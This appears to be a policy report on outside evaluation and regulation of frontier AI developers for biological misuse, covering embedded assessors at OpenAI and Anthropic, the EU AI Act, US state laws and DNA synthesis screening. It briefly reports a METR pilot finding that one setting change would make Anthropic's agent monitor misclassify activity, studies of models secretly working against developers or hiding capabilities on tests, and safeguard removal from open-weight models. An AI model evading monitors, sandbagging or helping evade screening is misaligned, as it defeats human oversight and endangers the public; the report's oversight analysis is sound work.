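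In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting would make the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that probably nobody would check it. Someone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems could hardly have found this. A later investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was more limited, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not question the model involved. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

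OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its models during training.

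The terms fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, which is longer than either pilot but not continuous. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

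Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety filter failed for a week and nobody reported it. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. This right gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, but the public wouldn't learn from such an explanation that the filter had failed.

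OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks the programme clearly breaks Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's main complaints are about terms that OpenAI and the assessors have themselves disclosed.

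### Anthropic's arrangement and the gap in biology

Anthropic has given outsiders more freedom. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a team from METR now has employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

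METR's first report under its new publication rules, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much these categories can cover. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's, although METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer and could tell them what kind of evidence was missing.

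Neither company has announced an embedded assessment of biological misuse. OpenAI's first four agreements concern how models behave during training and internal use. They might indirectly help address biological misuse, because a model that deceives its developers could also hide its ability in a biology test. But none of the four assessors is assigned to examine the biological classifiers, the ratings or the investigation of suspicious users.

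Anthropic uses SecureBio as a biosecurity reviewer, but on much weaker terms than it gives METR. Infobae reports that Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic itself says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and SecureBio lacks the last of these.

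There is a reasonable explanation for starting with companies' internal use of AI rather than with biology. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved AI agents inside the companies, and Charnock and colleagues chose internal use partly because outsiders can hardly assess it without working inside a company. Testers can ask a model about virology from anywhere. SecureBio needed special versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for its review, but its reviewers did not need to work inside OpenAI.

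Yet several of the disputed questions about biology also concern what happens inside a company. An embedded assessor at OpenAI could have found out whether the company lowered a rating in autumn 2025, which one, and what its staff knew at the time. An assessor at Anthropic could check the misuse cases that the company published without naming any institutions. Even METR's terms would not be enough for checking those cases, because they exclude customer data. A biological assessor would need at least a sample of conversations with the users' identities removed.

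### Problems with relying on outsiders

Few people understand both dangerous pathogens and how to test an AI model, and the same few organisations keep appearing in this work. SecureBio reviews models, supplies tests to public bodies, and wrote one of the main tests that developers run themselves. If SecureBio has overlooked a way a model could help an attacker, several apparently separate checks may all miss it.

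Outsiders can save scarce expertise by reviewing a developer's method instead of repeating its work. OpenAI arranged such a review before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High level in areas such as biology. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results. OpenAI reports that it changed the experiment in response to some suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review is reliable only if the developer describes its experiment honestly, since the reviewers don't run it themselves.

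Outside testing could also leak dangerous information. A version of a model without safeguards would be valuable to an attacker, and each additional organisation with access is another target to hack. Embedding assessors in the developer's offices reduces this risk, because the model and the most sensitive records can stay there. Charnock and colleagues count this security as a benefit of embedding, but warn that assessors on site may overhear trade secrets.

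Published results raise a similar problem. SecureBio withholds material that it considers hazardous, after checking its own list of dangerous topics or consulting experts from universities, civil society and governments. In a post collected by the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute similarly favours as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive biological data and successful jailbreaks. A reviewer can therefore report that a model failed, and how often, without publishing its answers.

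A harder problem is that reviewers depend on developers' goodwill. A tester who embarrasses a company might not receive the next model, and testers may know this without being told. SecureBio's record is somewhat reassuring. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's poor refusal score in July, and OpenAI still invited it to test GPT-6.2 Astra in October. But outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer has held back criticism.

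Changing who pays would help with part of this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* considers charitable funding too unpredictable and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. A reviewer would then be less afraid of losing one company's fee. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, would set up the fund, so the industry as a whole might still favour lenient reviewers. Each company would also still control reviewers' access.

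Staff can also move between reviewers and developers. A reviewer who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to antagonise it, and a former employee may judge old colleagues kindly. Whole organisations can have conflicts of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests that it values its independence, but a reviewer that might later be bought by the company it reviews has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

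Other industries restrict such moves. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions for AI auditors, and OpenAI includes "cool off periods" in the protocols for its embedded assessors. But these rules shrink an already small supply of experts. A virologist might refuse a four-month assessment if it barred her from working for any leading developer for a year afterward. Disclosing past employment reduces the supply much less, but it only warns readers of a possible bias.

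Outside review can also make people more confident than they should be. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, supplement its expertise and add an independent method. Customers who read that outsiders tested a model may assume the testers approved it, when the testers may have examined one danger for a few days and had no say in the release.

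A hypothetical example shows how much passing a review lowers the risk. Suppose one model in ten has a serious biological weakness and a short review finds half of such weaknesses. Of 100 models, ten would have the weakness and the review would miss five, so 95 models would pass. A model that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. A review that found nine weaknesses in ten would reduce that to about 1%. The short review is useful, but a company that relaxed its own testing because of it could easily end up with a more dangerous product.

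Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. At the lowest level, which they describe as the best of current practice, reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where reviewers see more private information and examine the whole company. A reviewer could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such a review.

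## What the law requires and what protects people if a developer fails

No outside reviewer can stop a release or force a developer to fix a weakness, so a warning may change nothing unless the law requires the developer to act. A law can require a developer to publish its safety policy, follow that policy, admit an auditor or meet an outside standard. A company with a lax policy could publish it, follow it and pass an audit of its compliance. Only an outside standard would make the policy stricter, and none of the main American or European laws yet sets one for biology.

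### The European Union

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The experts who drafted the safety guidance under the Act said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) says that companies must evaluate their models, document the results and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

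The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and request corrections. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. The firm in the first example above gained a net $200 million by releasing its model early, so a $1.2 billion fine would change its decision if it thought the chance of paying was more than one in six. But the Office would first have to show that the company had broken the rules, and the rules on biology are loose.

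Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (Mondaq, *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*). However, the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that sign must assess biological and other risks, send the Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators.

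*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. A company could give SecureBio a week with a model and argue that this was appropriate.

The code also covers the safety team. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to name the people who own, oversee, monitor and provide assurance about each risk. Companies must give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This goes further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, neither of which reserves a set budget for biological testing. However, the company still makes the first decision about what is appropriate.

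### How much discretion remains

In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI reviewed these rules in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The paper concludes that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the Office. Their methods, comparison groups and reporting formats differ, so the Office can't easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. The Office also has little information about what companies do when they get a worrying result.

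GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Companies should:

- evaluate the versions that trusted-access users get, because most tests have concentrated on the ordinary product;
- set up procedures for monitoring a model after release, passing concerns upwards and reporting incidents;
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand attack;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
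- report uplift in a standard format.

Several of these would fill gaps described in earlier sections. If OpenAI had reported the dangerous answers that its staff reportedly found in ChatGPT, a regulator could have asked why the company then lowered a risk rating. A report on safeguards might have included the share of dangerous requests that got past Fable's loosened filter. A developer that named its response to a test score in advance would also find it harder to explain away an awkward result.

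Some of the recommendations depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the code. SecureBio says that it and GovAI belong to a group, led by the research non-profit FAR.AI, that won a contract to help the Office monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. GovAI's experts therefore know the problem well but might gain work from stricter oversight.

There is a reasonable case for giving developers some discretion. If the EU had written a pass mark for LAB-Bench into law in 2024, the test would have been nearly useless a year later because models were scoring close to the maximum. An outside standard also needs a reliable measure. In June, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. A regulator that wrote a standard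 now might pick the wrong one.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as choices. As a compromise, she proposes a public list of such choices, which would let the Office see them without dictating them. The list would be most useful for the borderline decisions at CB-2 and Critical, where a company's reasons matter more than its scores.

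The Office may also lack the staff to use its powers. Two months after those powers took effect, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would give the Office something like the embedded assessors described above, but backed by a regulator.

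The Act's strictest duties may not apply to some biological models, such as ESM3, a specialised model that works with proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the Act's wording ambiguous about such models and argue that their developers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. A skilled attacker might find a specialised design tool more useful than a chatbot, so a law aimed at chatbots could miss part of the danger that the upper thresholds cover.

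### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. They must also publish a report when they release a new leading model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

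New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

| Law | In force | Main demands | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, document the work, report incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
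| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The duty to follow a published framework gives a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company promised to test every model for biological danger and then skipped a test to meet a launch date, California could sue. But the company writes the promise, so the law also gives it a reason to be vague. OpenAI set out its Californian and European duties in a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, and California may not be able to enforce commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

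The American fines are also small compared with the money at stake. In the earlier example, the four-week delay cost the firm 400 times as much as a $1 million penalty. A company has more to fear from the publicity, from investors who relied on a false statement, and from older laws with broader remedies, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company's staff ran the tests they reported and whether executives followed the company's procedures. But Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, so an annual audit would often examine a release decision after customers had moved to a newer model. Annual audits would therefore do more to improve a company's habits than to stop a particular release.

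In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register could help exclude auditors with conflicts of interest. SB 813's original text also offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but a developer approved by a lenient certifier could then expect to pay a smaller share of the cost of a disaster.

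### What the federal government can do

No federal law or executive order requires an AI company to refuse questions about biological weapons or to report the people who ask them, according to Antena 3's account of The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Members of Congress have proposed reporting duties and a few states have adopted their own rules, but concerns about privacy and the effect on the industry have kept reporting largely voluntary.

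A duty to report every suspicious question would probably do more harm than good, because the police would have to read thousands of innocent conversations to find a dangerous one. A narrower duty could apply when a user both receives dangerous instructions and states an intention to hurt someone. It would have covered the user who reportedly told ChatGPT that they planned to kill their parents, and it would give the company less discretion over what counts as a credible threat.

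President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 asking companies to submit their leading models for safety inspections, but Semafor describes the inspections as voluntary. The White House Accord, which he and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that signed it could still choose its own biological tests and decide what the results meant.

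Voluntary arrangements can have some effect when the government has other ways to apply pressure. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to them. Antena 3 reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic announced that it had blocked methods users had found to bypass the safeguards. The government therefore kept a leading model off the market until its developer made changes, which no outside reviewer has done.

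However, this episode is weak evidence that a system exists for preventing biological misuse. Export controls give the government power over foreign access, but they don't include a biological test that a company could prepare for or a court could examine. Officials could restrict one company's model and ignore a rival's equally dangerous one. An administration that wants American companies to beat foreign ones might also rarely use the power.

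### What the companies' leaders asked for

In a joint letter in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked Congress to require companies that manufacture DNA, and companies that sell the machines for making it, to check orders and customers and keep records. They asked Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider similar requirements. The letter, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces in full, contains no request for rules on AI models, although Semafor described it as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons.

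The leaders of AI companies who signed were asking the government to regulate another industry, but DNA manufacturers signed too, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. So did David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, who have both publicly criticised chatbots' answers about weapons. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) names two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, as the main organisers.

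The letter's claims about AI are fairly modest. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That makes the proposal easier to support and is also its main attraction as a second line of defence, because screening can stop an attacker whichever model they used, even one its developer never tested.

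### How DNA screening works

Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa, describes the present arrangement as largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip it may win the business. AI companies face the same problem with their classifiers. Gammack's company would benefit from a law that required its competitors to screen too, but that doesn't make his account of the incentives wrong.

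On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 guidance on DNA screening with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

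Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, so the government won't have to rely on suppliers' own claims that their screening works.

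This policy contains most of what the AI laws lack, including an outside standard, a public body that tests compliance, and a penalty large enough to matter to a university. It also requires suppliers to report suspicious orders to the authorities, whereas an AI company may, without telling the authorities, close the account of someone who asked how to make the same material.

The policy's main weakness is its scope, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow it. Suppliers might screen all their customers for convenience, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a later administration could change it, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

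王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays several experts' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would have the funds. Esvelt welcomed the move and thought it would make misuse harder. He also found some of the wording vague and worried about which orders escape scrutiny. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new synthesisers, not the many already in laboratories, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

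Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded research. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and cover everyone who sells in the United States or exports from it. California is considering its own requirement, AB 1864.

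Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers could adopt American rules, even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulators.

AI can also weaken screening. Gammack points out that databases of known threats become less reliable when a model can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps a dangerous function. A model might also help people evade screening, a weakness SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Screening can protect people from some failures by AI developers, but it is more effective if the developers' own safeguards work.

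### Several layers of protection

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures for preventing an engineered pandemic at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. The strategy combines several measures because RAND's researchers expect determined attackers to get past any single one. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report presents the danger as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

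In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who led the work, groups the measures into four kinds of defence. The first is controlling access to dangerous information through model safeguards and trusted access. The other three are keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while identifying who was responsible. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow down a sophisticated state programme. A state might be more afraid of being identified.

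A developer's safeguards matter even when other defences exist. Suppose, for illustration, that screening, early detection and emergency response each prevent half of the remaining harm. Together they would leave 12.5% of the original harm. Model safeguards that also prevented half would reduce this to 6.25%, so their complete failure would double the harm.

A failure in one layer can also weaken another. If the unprotected model helped attackers evade screening, so that screening prevented only a fifth of the harm instead of half, 20% would remain. That is more than three times as much as when the developer's safeguards worked. A developer's mistakes therefore still matter, even though other defences reduce the harm they cause.

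Britain is paying for defences that don't depend on judging whether an AI model is dangerous. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Testing AI models for danger remains the job of the UK AI Security Institute. Early warning and faster vaccines would also help against a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

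The UK government is providing £100 million for an AI biosecurity lab. OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) stresses in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, and they can't be used to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. They also encourage the lab to build its work around the donors' products.

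The lab's dependence on the companies would be a bigger problem if the lab had to decide whether their models were safe. It could still matter if the lab's scientists found a weakness in a donor's model and had to decide whether to announce it. Stan also notes that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, so the lab will not protect anyone for some time.

### Models that anyone can download

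Some critics think that even perfect safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic would achieve little, because other developers release open-weight models of similar ability within months. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately. Its developer can't then suspend users, read their conversations or update the filters on their copies.

There is strong evidence that people can remove these models' safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI could tamper with all 21 leading open-weight models it tested. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial", and that the models it tested were about as capable as the leading closed ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reported in March 2026 that thousands of altered versions were already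 available online. It put the best open models about 15% behind closed systems in general performance, but that figure doesn't establish how far behind they are in biology.

Few open-weight developers test for these dangers thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for such models and examines 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A safety team at Anthropic, however careful, can't control how these developers test their models.

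Developers might be able to make open models safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with texts about biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models resisted much more retraining on such texts than models with other safeguards did, without losing unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than today's leading models. Guerra doubts whether anyone will ever make a model fully tamper-resistant.

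The critics are right that a closed model's safeguards lose much of their value once an equally capable open model is available. Until then, the safeguards give other defences time to take effect. If a dangerous new ability had appeared in a closed model in November 2026 and in an open one 11 months later, the new American screening policy would have been in full force before attackers could use that ability without restrictions. The closed model's developer could also have warned governments what to expect.

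Safeguards also deter people who would ask a chatbot for help but would not go to the trouble of finding, altering and running another model. Suppose that 70 of 100 would-be attackers gave up when a popular chatbot refused. The risk would fall, but by less than 70%, because the other 30 would probably include the most capable and determined. Those 30 would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid detection.

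Delay is most valuable near the upper thresholds. If a closed model is the first that can help experts create a new kind of weapon, attackers have no equally good open model to use instead, and the developer's judgement matters a great deal. The case for strict filters is weaker for abilities that open models already have, because the filters then mainly stop the least determined attackers and still inconvenience scientists. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude too soon that open models already match its own, and would need evidence of what those models can do in biology, beyond the fact that they exist.
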